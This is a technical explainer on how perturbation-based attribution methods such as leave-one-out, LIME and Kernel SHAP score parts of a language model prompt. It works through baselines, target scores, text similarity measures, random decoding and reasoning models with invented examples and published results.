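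With three units, the regression saves no model evaluations because it still uses every mask. It helps with longer prompts, where one fits the surrogate to only a sample of masks. Lundberg and Lee report that estimating all the scores jointly in this way takes fewer model evaluations than sampling the classic formula separately for each feature. The resulting scores are estimates, and their error depends on how many masks are sampled.

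Local accuracy is easy to confuse with local fidelity. It guarantees that the surrogate matches the target score on the full prompt, but not on any other prompt a user is likely to care about. In the refund case, the surrogate predicts 2/3 for a message with two of the three phrases, but the true target score is 0.

### Three methods on the same rules

The scores in each vector below follow the order of the phrases in the first column.

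| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME, equal weights | Kernel SHAP |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Refund: "arrived broken" and "receipt attached" and "bought last week" | (1, 1, 1) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Flag: "gift cards" or "wire transfer" or "act now" | (0, 0, 0) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Mixed: "receipt attached" and either "arrived broken" or "wrong colour" | (1, 0, 0) | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |

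*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* describes each score from such methods as a linear combination of the model's predictions for different sets of features. With three phrases, the methods differ only in how much weight they give a phrase's effect when zero, one or two of the other phrases are present. Leave-one-out gives all the weight to the case with two others. Equally weighted LIME gives a quarter to zero, a half to one and a quarter to two. Kernel SHAP gives a third to each.

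A refund phrase has an effect only when both other refund phrases are present, so its scores are 1, 1/4 and 1/3. A flag phrase has an effect only when no other flag phrase is present, so its scores are 0, 1/4 and 1/3. Both have a Shapley value of 1/3 because Kernel SHAP gives the same weight to the case where all the other phrases are present and the case where none are.

A rule that requires all three phrases and a rule that requires any one of them therefore get the same Shapley vector. The constant differed between the two rules in the LIME fit, but Kernel SHAP sets it to the target score of the empty message, which is 0 for both. Someone who sees three scores of 1/3 can't tell whether deleting one phrase would reverse the decision or leave it unchanged.

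Leave-one-out separates these two rules, but it can't tell the flag rule from the broken filter that flags every message. Kernel SHAP can, because it divides the difference between the outputs for the full and empty messages. The broken filter flags both, so all three scores are zero. The two methods complement each other, and running both need not take more model calls. The masks that remove a single unit are among the most heavily weighted in Kernel SHAP, and a user who includes all of them in the sample can calculate the leave-one-out scores from the same outputs.

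*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. If the units don't interact, each has the same effect in every combination, and all three methods return that effect.

### How an interaction is divided

Any target score can be broken down into a contribution from each unit, an extra contribution from each pair, another from each group of three, and so on. The extra contribution of a group is its effect minus the contributions of all the smaller groups inside it. The Shapley value divides each group's extra contribution equally among its members.

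In the refund case there is only one contribution, a 1 that belongs to the group of three, and each phrase gets a third of it. The flag case takes more steps:

1. Each phrase alone contributes 1.
2. Each pair contributes −1, because two phrases together still score 1 and not 2.
3. The group of three contributes 1, which brings the total back to 1.
4. Each phrase belongs to two pairs, so it gets 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3.

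The phrases thus reach the same score from quite different contributions, and the attribution vector keeps only the sum.

Equal division can give a word a score that seems to contradict its role in the sentence. In an invented example, the sentiment score is 0 for the empty text, 0 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 1 for "not bad". Combining the words adds 1 − 0 − (−2) = 3 beyond their separate scores, and each word gets half. "Not" scores 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 and "bad" scores −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. The negative score for "bad" is correct as an average over the two orders in which the words can be added, but removing "bad" from the full text would lower the sentiment from 1 to 0.

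Contributions can also cancel. Suppose a model flags a message if it contains exactly one of two phrases, and the message contains both. Each phrase raises the target score by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are 0 even though the decision depends only on these phrases. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves more generally that a feature can be relevant to a prediction and still have an exact Shapley value of 0. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a unit, even when the calculation uses every mask.

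Repetition changes the division as well. Suppose a refund requires a receipt and a reason. If the message states each once, both statements score 1/2. If the customer gives the same reason twice, in different words, the message has the structure of the mixed case. The receipt scores 2/3 and the two versions of the reason score 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. The customer has added no information, but the receipt now appears twice as important as the reason. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, raise this problem for datasets in which one feature duplicates another. The scores depend on whether the analyst counts the duplicate as a separate player.

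Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want credit divided this way. They use a philosopher's example about beetles that grow long wings at a certain temperature if they carry either of two mutations. When a beetle carries both, people prefer the temperature as the explanation, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. This is the mixed case again, with the temperature in place of the receipt. Leave-one-out gives the temperature a score of 1 and each mutation 0, which fits that preference, while the Shapley value gives the mutations a third of the credit between them.

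But leave-one-out has this advantage because it assigns zero to the mutations, even though the wings would not have grown without at least one of them. Leave-one-out directly shows which single edit would have changed the outcome. The Shapley value suits a user who wants every contributing unit to receive some credit and can accept that a score's size doesn't predict the effect of an edit.

### Other methods called SHAP

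Many people use "SHAP" to mean any estimate of Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) surveys 24 algorithms and sorts them by how they remove a feature and how they estimate the values without trying every combination of features. Kernel SHAP is one estimation method, and two others matter for text.

**Permutation sampling** follows the definition directly. It adds the units one by one in a random order, records how each one changes the model's output, then repeats this in the reverse order. According to the SHAP library's documentation, one cycle takes 2 × (m + 1) evaluations of the model, which is 26 for the restaurant sentence. The scores always add up to the right total, and a single cycle gives exact scores if no interaction involves more than two units.

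The refund case has a three-way interaction, so one cycle isn't enough. Adding the phrases in the order 1, 2, 3 gives all the credit to phrase 3, and the reverse order gives it all to phrase 1. The average is (1/2, 0, 1/2), so phrase 2 gets no credit. Averaging over more random orders brings the scores towards 1/3 each.

**The partition method** puts neighbouring tokens into small groups, combines these into larger groups, and then divides credit down the resulting tree. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive together. According to the documentation, the time needed for exact computation grows with the square of the number of features if the tree is balanced, whereas for Kernel SHAP it grows exponentially.

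Owen values equal Shapley values for linear models but not in general. If "arrived broken" and "receipt attached" form one group and "bought last week" is on its own, four of the six orders keep the group together, and "bought last week" comes last in two of those four. The refund scores become (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), although the rule treats all three phrases alike. The flag rule again gives the same scores.

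The library uses the partition method for text by default, so someone who runs the library on a prompt and reports "Kernel SHAP values" has probably computed something else. In the sentiment tutorial, a plain call to the library's general explainer starts the partition method, and SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* names the same method for an example that explains generated summaries. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, the method often leaves credit on a group of tokens instead of dividing it further when the number of evaluations is limited. In one review from the sentiment tutorial, for example, the nine tokens of "am willing to put up with a lot." receive a single score of 0.016.

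### Conditional expectation or fixed baseline?

The Shapley formula requires v(S), the target score when the input contains only the units in S. Few models accept an input with gaps, so the missing units have to be replaced, and researchers disagree about what to replace them with.

Take the restaurant sentence without its third word: "I am ___ sure if I really like this restaurant a lot". There are three main options:

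- **Fixed baseline.** Put the same neutral filler, such as an ellipsis, into every gap.
- **Marginal expectation.** Fill the gap with material drawn at random from other texts, regardless of the words around it, and average the target scores.
- **Conditional expectation.** Fill the gap only with material that fits the words that remain, in proportion to how likely it is there, and average the target scores.

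Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they assume that features are independent, which lets Kernel SHAP use the marginal expectation instead. If they also assume the model is linear, they can use a single average input as a fixed baseline. Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the marginal expectation, even though SHAP values are defined by the conditional one.

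The difference can be large for text. The most plausible word between "I am" and "sure if" is "not", so a conditional fill would often restore a masked "not". Removing "not" alone would then hardly change the target score. Some of the credit for the negation would go to "if", because its presence makes an earlier "not" likely.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a defect, because a feature that the model never uses can receive credit. Their example is a model that outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the average output is 2.5. In one rare case x and y are both 5, and the output is 25. Knowing either value is enough to infer the other, so x and y split the difference of 22.5 equally and get 11.25 each. With a fixed baseline, x gets 0. They also tested a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features,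 and the conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

They also show that the conditional version is fragile when data are sparse. If no other example shares any feature value with the input, knowing a single feature identifies the input, and all features get equal scores whatever the model does. Data are extremely sparse for long prompts, since hardly any other text shares even ten words with them in the same places. A conditional fill for text therefore has to come from another language model, and the scores then depend partly on that second model.

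The argument for the conditional version is that an auditor may be looking for indirect influence. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. If a model relies on an applicant's postcode but never receives their race, race would score zero under a fixed baseline but could get a substantial score under a conditional expectation that counts race among the features.

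The other two options also feed the model inputs unlike anything it was trained on, so the scores partly reflect how it handles nonsense. Slack et al. (2020, cited in Kumar et al.) exploited this by building models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on Kernel SHAP's artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

A fixed baseline also has to be chosen, and Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral one may not exist. They describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline for every feature. Being male scores 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the model's predictions are identical under both codings.

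Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, and the dispute continues. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists much the same trade-offs: fixed values can create unrealistic inputs, while conditional sampling takes more computation and can credit features that have no influence on the output.

For a language model that one can only query, a fixed baseline and a conditional expectation largely measure different things. A fixed baseline measures how the output changes when particular text replaces a unit, which anyone can check by sending the edited prompt. A conditional expectation measures how much a unit helps to predict the output, given what else is usually true of such texts. The fixed baseline is better suited to claims about what the model responds to. It is also what most users compute in practice, since the SHAP library's text tool replaces removed tokens with a mask token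 or an ellipsis.

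## Which number is explained when the model's output is text?

LIME and Kernel SHAP need a single real number, the target score, for each perturbed prompt. A language model returns next-token probabilities or only text, so whoever applies the method must choose how to compute the score from that output.

### The probability of a class word

The easiest case is a prompt that asks for a label. The target score can then be the probability of the label's token, which the model computes in a single step.

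This number can fall for reasons unrelated to the choice of label. Suppose deleting a word makes the restaurant sentence so odd that half of the time the model would begin its answer with "The" or "I" instead of a label, and each label's probability halves. "Neutral" drops from 0.979 to 0.489, and the explanation attributes the drop to the deleted word, although the deletion changed only the format of the answer and not the relative probabilities of the labels.

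Comparing two labels avoids the problem. The log probability of "Neutral" minus that of "Positive" is −0.0214 + 4.8219 = 4.80 before the deletion, and it is still 4.80 afterwards because the deletion scaled both probabilities by the same factor. But explaining this difference only addresses why the model prefers "Neutral" to "Positive".

### Why log-odds reveal what a probability hides

When a model is almost certain, its probability has little room to move. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no upper limit. The table compares three drops in the probability of a label:

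| Probability before and after | Drop in probability | Drop in log probability | Drop in log-odds |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0.9999 to 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 2.30 |
| 0.60 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.010 to 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.30 | 2.31 |

In the first row, the chance of any other answer rises tenfold, yet the original answer's probability and log probability hardly change. Taking the log spreads out small probabilities but not those close to 1, so switching to log probability doesn't help when the model is confident.

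The scale also affects whether units appear to interact. Suppose a triage model's log-odds for "urgent" are −2 when a patient's note contains no warning signs, 3 with either of two signs alone, and 8 with both. Each sign adds 5 whether or not the other is present, so leave-one-out, LIME without a penalty and Kernel SHAP all give it a score of 5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.119, 0.953 and 0.9997. On the probability scale, leave-one-out gives each sign 0.047 and Kernel SHAP gives it 0.44, and the two signs look redundant, like the phrases in the flag case.

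Log-odds also change the scores in Delaunay's illustration of two redundant signs. Removing one sign cut the odds from about 90 to 1 to about 17 to 1, so its score is 1.69 in log-odds, compared with 0.046 in probability.

Log-odds have drawbacks too. They give a large score to a change from 0.9999 to 0.999, which would almost never alter the answer. They are infinite if the software rounds a probability to 0 or 1. They also magnify the change of format described above, where the log-odds of "Neutral" fell by 3.9 as its probability fell from 0.979 to 0.489. Log-odds are better suited to finding what the model responds to at all, and probabilities to measuring how often the answer would change. Tests with planted rules, such as Delaunay's code words, can check whether explanations based on log-odds recover the planted words.

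### The log probability of a fixed response

A longer answer has no single class word. The usual target is the probability that the model would write the original response again, word for word, after the perturbed prompt. One feeds the response to the model token by token and reads off the probability of each token, a procedure known as forced decoding. If the response y has ℓ tokens and x is the perturbed prompt, the summed target is

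log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

and the averaged target is this sum divided by ℓ. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average in MExGen, their framework for explaining generated text. Captum, a library of explanation methods for models built with PyTorch, uses the sum.

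Suppose a passage contains the phrase "in Houston" and the model answers a question about a singer with "She was born in Houston". The log probabilities below are invented, with one token per word:

| Response token | Full prompt | Without "in Houston" | Drop |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| She | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| was | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| born | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| in | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
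| Houston | −0.02 | −6.00 | 5.98 |
| **Sum** | −0.23 | −6.45 | 6.22 |

The leave-one-out score of "in Houston" is 6.22 with the sum and 1.24 with the average. Because ℓ is the same for every perturbed prompt, averaging divides all scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Averaging does affect comparisons between responses of different lengths. It can also affect which units LIME selects with Lasso, since a fixed penalty removes more units when the target scores are smaller.

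Captum can also explain the plain probability of the response, but this works badly for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The target is then close to zero for nearly every mask, and even a slight penalty on the coefficients can outweigh it.

Forced decoding needs more access than many providers offer. The interface must accept a response supplied by the user and return the probability of every token in it. A list of the 20 most likely alternatives may not be enough, because "Houston" might not be among them after the deletion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to scores for the entire vocabulary whenever they use this target.

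Scoring a fixed response also ties the explanation to one wording. If deleting part of the prompt makes the model answer "Houston is her birthplace" instead, the log probability of the original response falls even though the answer is the same.

### One vector or a matrix

The last column of the Houston table shows that the phrase mattered for the word "Houston" and hardly at all for the other four, which we can't see from the column's sum alone. If we compute a column like this for every unit in the prompt, we get a matrix with one row per output token and one column per input unit. Adding up its rows gives the vector for the whole response.

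Each row is conditional on the output tokens that came before it. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a procedure in which the analyst explains the first output token, appends it to the prompt, and explains the second without perturbing the first. The later rows therefore leave out any influence that passes through earlier output tokens. If a model answers "Yes, because ..." and a phrase in the prompt decides the "Yes", the rows for the justification may show little effect of that phrase, since the "Yes" is already fixed.

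According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the library's LIME and Kernel SHAP return only the vector for the full response. Captum's source code, as published in April 2026, has the same restriction, but it allows a matrix for feature ablation (leave-one-out) and for two other ways of computing Shapley values. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* listed 0.9.0 as the newest release in July 2026. Users can check whether the restriction applies to their version by seeing if the result's field for token-level scores is empty.

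The mathematics doesn't require this restriction. For each perturbed prompt, Captum computes the log probability of every response token and then adds up these values. A user who saved the values separately could fit one surrogate per response token without sending any more prompts to the model.

The SHAP library's partition method instead always produces one set of scores per output token. To compare it with their own methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues added up each input feature's scores across the output tokens, which is equivalent to explaining the summed log probability of those tokens.

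### When the model returns only text

With text alone, a scalarizer has to produce the number. Scoring a reply as 1 or 0 works for a clear decision, but for open-ended text most scalarizers measure how much the new response resembles the original one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues test five of this kind:

- **Embedding similarity.** A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine between the two lists.
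- **BERTScore.** This measure pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, judged by embeddings from the language model BERT, and averages the similarities.
- **BARTScore.** A separate language model, BART, reads the new response, and the score is the average log probability it gives to the original response.
- **SUMM.** This works like BARTScore but uses a summarisation model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived it from an example in the SHAP library.
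- **Entailment.** A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another estimates the log-odds that the original response entails the new one.

The direction of the entailment test matters. If the original response is "She was born in Houston in 1981" and the new one is "She was born in Houston", the original entails the new one, so the score stays high even though the year is gone. Testing whether the new response entails the original would catch the omission.

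Similarity scores, unlike log probabilities, also make it hard to distinguish evidence against the response from no evidence. If the word "like" in the restaurant sentence counts against "Neutral", deleting it raises the log probability of that label. But the text of the answer is still "Neutral", and its similarity to the original answer cannot rise above 1. With deterministic decoding, a leave-one-out score based on cosine similarity is therefore never negative.

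*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a simpler similarity, the cosine between the TF-IDF vectors of the new response and the original. This needs no additional model, but it compares words rather than meanings, so a response with the opposite decision can score as more similar than a paraphrase. Suppose the original response is "Your refund is approved". With plain word counts instead of TF-IDF, "Your refund is denied" has a similarity of 3/4 = 0.75, because it shares three of four words, while "We have approved your refund" has a similarity of 3/√20 ≈ 0.67.

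TokenSHAP sends the model every prompt with one token removed, plus a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity over the combinations that include it minus the average over those that don't. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call the result a Shapley value, but if every combination counts equally, this difference is the Banzhaf value, as in equally weighted LIME.

The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts from the Alpaca dataset and comparing the average score of the real words with that of the inserted ones. The difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when the language model Llama 3 rated the words itself. Random scores should show no difference on average, but they gave 0.017 in this test, so chance alone produced a difference about half as large as TokenSHAP's.

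*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) borrows from voting theory rather than measuring similarity, and treats each input token as a voter who helps to elect one of the possible answers. The software records which answer the model generates for each perturbed prompt, and a token gets credit for an answer whenever adding it makes that answer more probable. With deterministic decoding, that happens when adding the token switches the output to that answer. Users don't have to list the possible answers in advance, and each answer the model generates gets its own token scores. Only increases in probability count, so a token that makes an answer less probable gets no negative score for it. The approach suits short answers best, because long responses rarely repeat word for word.

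### How far the scalarizers agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much the choice matters by explaining the same responses with each scalarizer and comparing how the resulting scores ranked the units. One test used 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset, summarised by DistilBART, a model with 306 million parameters, and a variant of LIME. The other used 1,000 questions about short passages from the SQuAD dataset, answered by Flan-T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, and a variant of SHAP. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

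| Scalarizers compared | Summaries | Question answering |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| BARTScore and SUMM | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Embedding similarity and BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore and entailment | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore and BARTScore | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Log probability and BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Log probability and embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Log probability and entailment | 0.55 | 0.44 |
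| Log probability and BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The text-only scalarizers agree with one another much more than any of them agrees with the log probability, so their agreement is weak evidence that the log probability would give similar results. Both models are small by current standards. The two tests also differ in task, model and attribution method, so it is unclear what causes the differences between the columns.

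In a second experiment on the summaries, the researchers removed the tokens that each version ranked highest and measured how much the output changed, using three of the scalarizers in turn. A version generally did best when the change was measured with its own scalarizer, so this kind of test can easily favour a method that shares its measure. The log-probability version did well on all three measures, and the researchers recommend it wherever log probabilities are available. Of the text-only options, BERTScore came closest to it.

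People judged differently. The researchers showed explanations of summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Of these, 57% said the BERTScore version better explained how the model produced the summary, while 35% chose the log-probability version. The participants also preferred the BERTScore version by 64% to 31%. But they could not observe what the model relied on, so their answers measure how convincing an explanation looks.

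### LIME with and without probabilities

Rezaee and colleagues compared two versions of LIME on models that wrote short biographies from a list of facts. Both versions explain one sentence of a response by scoring the sentences of the prompt, but they differ in their target score. The version with access to probabilities uses the drop in the response sentence's log probability under forced decoding. The text-only version generates a new response for each perturbed prompt and scores how much the response has deteriorated.

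To evaluate an explanation, the researchers generated two new responses, one from only the prompt sentences with positive scores and one from all the other sentences. A separate model estimated how strongly each new response entailed the sentence being explained. A good explanation gives a high value for the first response and a low value for the second, so a larger gap is better.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.149 for LIME with probabilities, 0.131 for LIME without them, and −0.244 for random selections. The standard deviations across repeated runs were 0.007 and 0.011 for the two LIME versions, so LIME did only slightly worse on this test with text alone.

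The two versions of LIME have similar gaps but choose quite different sentences. Rezaee and colleagues also ranked the facts by simple string matching with the output. The top sentence from text-only LIME was in the two highest-scoring levels of that ranking in 94% of cases, compared with only 17% for LIME with probabilities. The text-only version seems to give higher scores to facts whose words reappear in the response. That is often reasonable when the task is largely to restate facts, but it may work less well when a model summarises freely or decides something. The gap depends only on which sentences have positive scores, so it doesn't test whether the scores are the right size.

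### What random decoding does to the target

If the system samples its tokens at random, the number a scalarizer computes from the text is also random. Suppose a shop's model grants a refund with probability 0.9, whether or not the prompt contains a certain phrase. With one response per prompt, the decisions with and without the phrase differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, and in those cases leave-one-out gives the irrelevant phrase a score of 1 or −1. Averaging 20 responses per prompt reduces the standard error of the score from 0.42 to about 0.09.

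Similarity targets have a second source of noise because the original response is only one sample. Running the unchanged prompt again would usually produce a response whose similarity to the original is below 1. A user can run it several times to see how much the similarity varies without any deletion. Scores smaller than that variation may be noise. The log probability of a fixed response does not have this problem, since forced decoding samples no tokens.

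Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which properties of Shapley values survive random decoding. The formula uses the target score of most masks more than once, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus sign. With two units A and B, the scores are

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

φ_B = ½ [v(B) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(A)]

When we add the scores, v(A) and v(B) cancel, and the total is v(A, B) − v(∅). But suppose the software queries the model again each time it needs a value, and the prompt with only A gets a refund in the first query and none in the second. Then the v(A) terms leave ½ × 1 − ½ × 0 = ½, so the scores add up to ½ more than they should.

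Their remedy is to query the model once for each mask, cache the result and reuse it. The scores then satisfy all the Shapley properties for the stored values. Caching also reduces the number of calls from m × 2ᵐ to 2ᵐ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for 10 units. But Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several draws per mask brings the scores closer to the model's expected behaviour, but without a cache the scores can still add up to the wrong total.

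Their paper also lists symmetry and a score of zero for irrelevant units as properties that hold without a cache, but this is true only in a narrow sense. Two units must get the same score if their measured effects happen to be identical in every combination, which Naudot and colleagues concede may not be likely. In practice, two interchangeable phrases will usually get different scores.

Kernel SHAP resembles the cached version if the software queries each mask only once, because the regression then forces the scores to add up to the difference between the values measured for the full and empty prompts. One unusual response to either prompt changes that total and shifts every unit's score, so it makes sense to repeat these two queries more often than the others.

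Naudot and colleagues also propose a sliding window, which calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time while keeping all other units in the prompt, then averages over the windows. In the mixed case, with a window of two and the phrases in the order "receipt attached", "arrived broken", "wrong colour", the scores are 1, 1/4 and 1/2. The last two phrases play identical roles but get different scores, and the total is 1.75 instead of 1.

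In their experiment, GPT-4.1 mini read a list of symptoms and named the most likely disease. Each symptom was a unit, the temperature was 0.2, and the number explained was the embedding similarity between the new answer and the original. The researchers compared each faster method with the uncached Shapley scores. As the number of symptoms changed, agreement varied least for the cached version, more for a window of three, and most for leave-one-out. Between 4 and 10 symptoms, running time grew exponentially for the cached and uncached Shapley calculations, and roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms for leave-one-out and the window. Because the uncached scores also contain random noise, the experiment shows which faster methods resemble the full calculation, but not which scores best describe the model.

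### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write reasoning before the answer, and the answer depends on both the prompt and that reasoning. When perturbing the prompt, one can either hold the original reasoning text fixed or let the model write new reasoning.

The choice of which number to explain can matter a lot. In an invented example, a customer's message contains "receipt attached", the model reasons "The customer has a receipt, so the conditions are met", and the probability of a refund is 0.98.

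- **Fixed reasoning.** We delete the phrase from the message but keep the reasoning, which still mentions a receipt. The probability falls to 0.97, and the phrase scores 0.01.
- **New reasoning.** We delete the phrase and the model reasons again. It now usually notes that the receipt is missing, the average probability over many runs is 0.05, and the phrase scores 0.93.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different effects. With the reasoning held fixed, the score measures only the prompt's direct influence on the answer, whereas with new reasoning it measures the total influence, including any that passes through the reasoning. Someone who wants to know whether the customer's wording affected the decision needs the total. A small score with fixed reasoning doesn't show that the phrase was unimportant, because the reasoning may repeat it.

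Including the reasoning in the fixed response does not solve the problem, because the summed log probability would then cover perhaps 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a handful of answer tokens. The scores would mostly explain the wording of the reasoning.

Holding the reasoning fixed requires its full text and an interface that accepts that text back as the model's own words, so it isn't possible with services that hide the reasoning. Generating new reasoning for each query works with text-only access, but it brings back random decoding and makes every query slow, as Delaunay's timings showed.

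Naudot and colleagues also note this drawback and suggest applying the same method with the steps of the reasoning, rather than the pieces of the prompt, as the units. The scores would then estimate how much each step contributes to the final answer. Combined with an explanation based on new reasoning, these scores could help trace a phrase's influence from the prompt through a particular step to the decision.

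## What replaces a removed token, and how large should the units be?

Removing a unit always means replacing it, even if only by joining the words on either side. A leave-one-out score, for example, compares the original text with the altered text, so a different replacement can change the score for the same prompt and model.

### Four ways to remove a word

Suppose a model labels the review "The soup was not good." as positive or negative. Four common removal rules produce these perturbed prompts:

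| Removal rule | Without "not" | Without "good" | Without both |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Deletion | The soup was good. | The soup was not. | The soup was. |
| Placeholder | The soup was … good. | The soup was not …. | The soup was … …. |
| Neutral text | The soup was also good. | The soup was not red. | The soup was also red. |
| Rewriting by another model | The soup was very good. | The soup was not hot. | The soup was served late. |

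As an invented example, suppose the log-odds of "negative" are 3 for the full review, −4 after deleting "not" ("The soup was good."), 0.5 after replacing it with an ellipsis, and −5 after rewriting the sentence as "The soup was very good." The leave-one-out score of "not" is then 7 with deletion, 2.5 with the placeholder and 8 with rewriting.

Deleting "not" leaves a grammatical review with the opposite meaning, so the deletion tests whether the model responds to the negation. Deleting "good" leaves a fragment, and the output may change because the word is missing or because the sentence is incomplete.

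Replacing a token with a placeholder tests how the model handles a visible gap, which it may partly fill in from the context. Someone who runs the model locally can use a mask token, which some models are trained to treat as a hidden word, or a padding token, which normally just makes texts equally long. If someone types the names of these tokens into a chat window, the model may process them only as odd pieces of text.

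Neutral text keeps the sentence intact and tests "not" against "also". The difficulty is finding words that really are neutral for the task.

Rewriting also keeps the sentence intact, but the new words have effects of their own. Replacing "not" with "very" makes the praise stronger, which raises the score of "not". Replacing "good" with "hot" gives "The soup was not hot.", which is still a complaint, so "good" may score close to zero. If the rewriting model picks words by how likely they are in context, the result approximates the conditional expectation from the dispute about Kernel SHAP.

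### When the text is broken

The fragment "The soup was." is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike most of the text in a model's training data. The output may change because the text is broken, and the explanation may wrongly attribute this change to the missing words. For example, a chat model might respond by asking for the rest of the sentence. A similarity-based target score would then drop sharply, whatever the missing words meant.

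Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, the change in output is clearly caused by replacing part of the input. The problem they see is that people take a score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but the model's response to unfamiliar text also depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights. They give the example of a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. If a mask token replaces the removed word, every explanation uses the model's output for that token, which never appeared in the training data.

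On this view, the scores correctly measure how the model responds to edited prompts, but it is a mistake to assume that they also show how it processes intact ones.

Hase and colleagues propose training models on texts with pieces missing. This lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. But a user who can only query a model can't retrain it, so they have to choose the least disruptive removal rule.

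The best way to handle removed tokens depends on how the model was trained. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the removed tokens with a mask token or hid them from the model's attention. With RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower when they deleted the tokens than when they hid them. But BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to fill in masked words, so their training inputs already contained mask tokens.

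Most chat models learned to predict the next token instead. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of one such model, Gemma-2b. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the tokens in film-review sentences and counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than about 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods for choosing which tokens to replace.

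| Replacement | General instruction-following version | Version fine-tuned on the task |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Rewriting by an editor model | 1–11% | 0–2% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Hiding tokens from attention | 63–81% | 0% |
| Mask or unknown-word symbol | 93–100% | 0–2% |

Deletion therefore looks safer than a mask symbol for a general-purpose model. But the percentages measure how unusual the text is to the model, not how much the answer changes as a result.

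The amount of missing text matters too. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that deleting one token lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 1.1 to 4.9 points on three datasets, while LIME's perturbed texts, which lack about half their words, lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7 points. Some of the larger loss is expected, because half of the evidence is missing. Still, leave-one-out is less exposed to the problem than LIME or Kernel SHAP, which gives heavy weight to prompts with only one unit left.

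### What fluent rewriting costs

To avoid broken text, another model can fill the gaps left by removed words. Pham and colleagues tested one such method, which replaces one word at a time with BERT's predictions and averages the results, weighting each by the probability BERT assigns to that prediction.

The method fails on predictable words. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when it is hidden. The replacement is therefore almost always the original word, and "hot" scores close to zero. The score stayed close to zero when the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer three times, so it reflected BERT's predictions and not the classifier's behaviour. Across the three datasets, BERT's top prediction was the original word between 49% and 65% of the time.

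Pham and colleagues found no evidence that this method was better than deleting each word. They also showed that a test can easily favour the method that shares its removal rule. On a dataset of sentence pairs, they removed the highest-scoring words and measured the model's remaining confidence, where lower is better. Leave-one-out with deletion did better than the BERT method when the test deleted the words (0.25 against 0.39), but worse when the test replaced them with BERT's suggestions (0.33 against 0.28).

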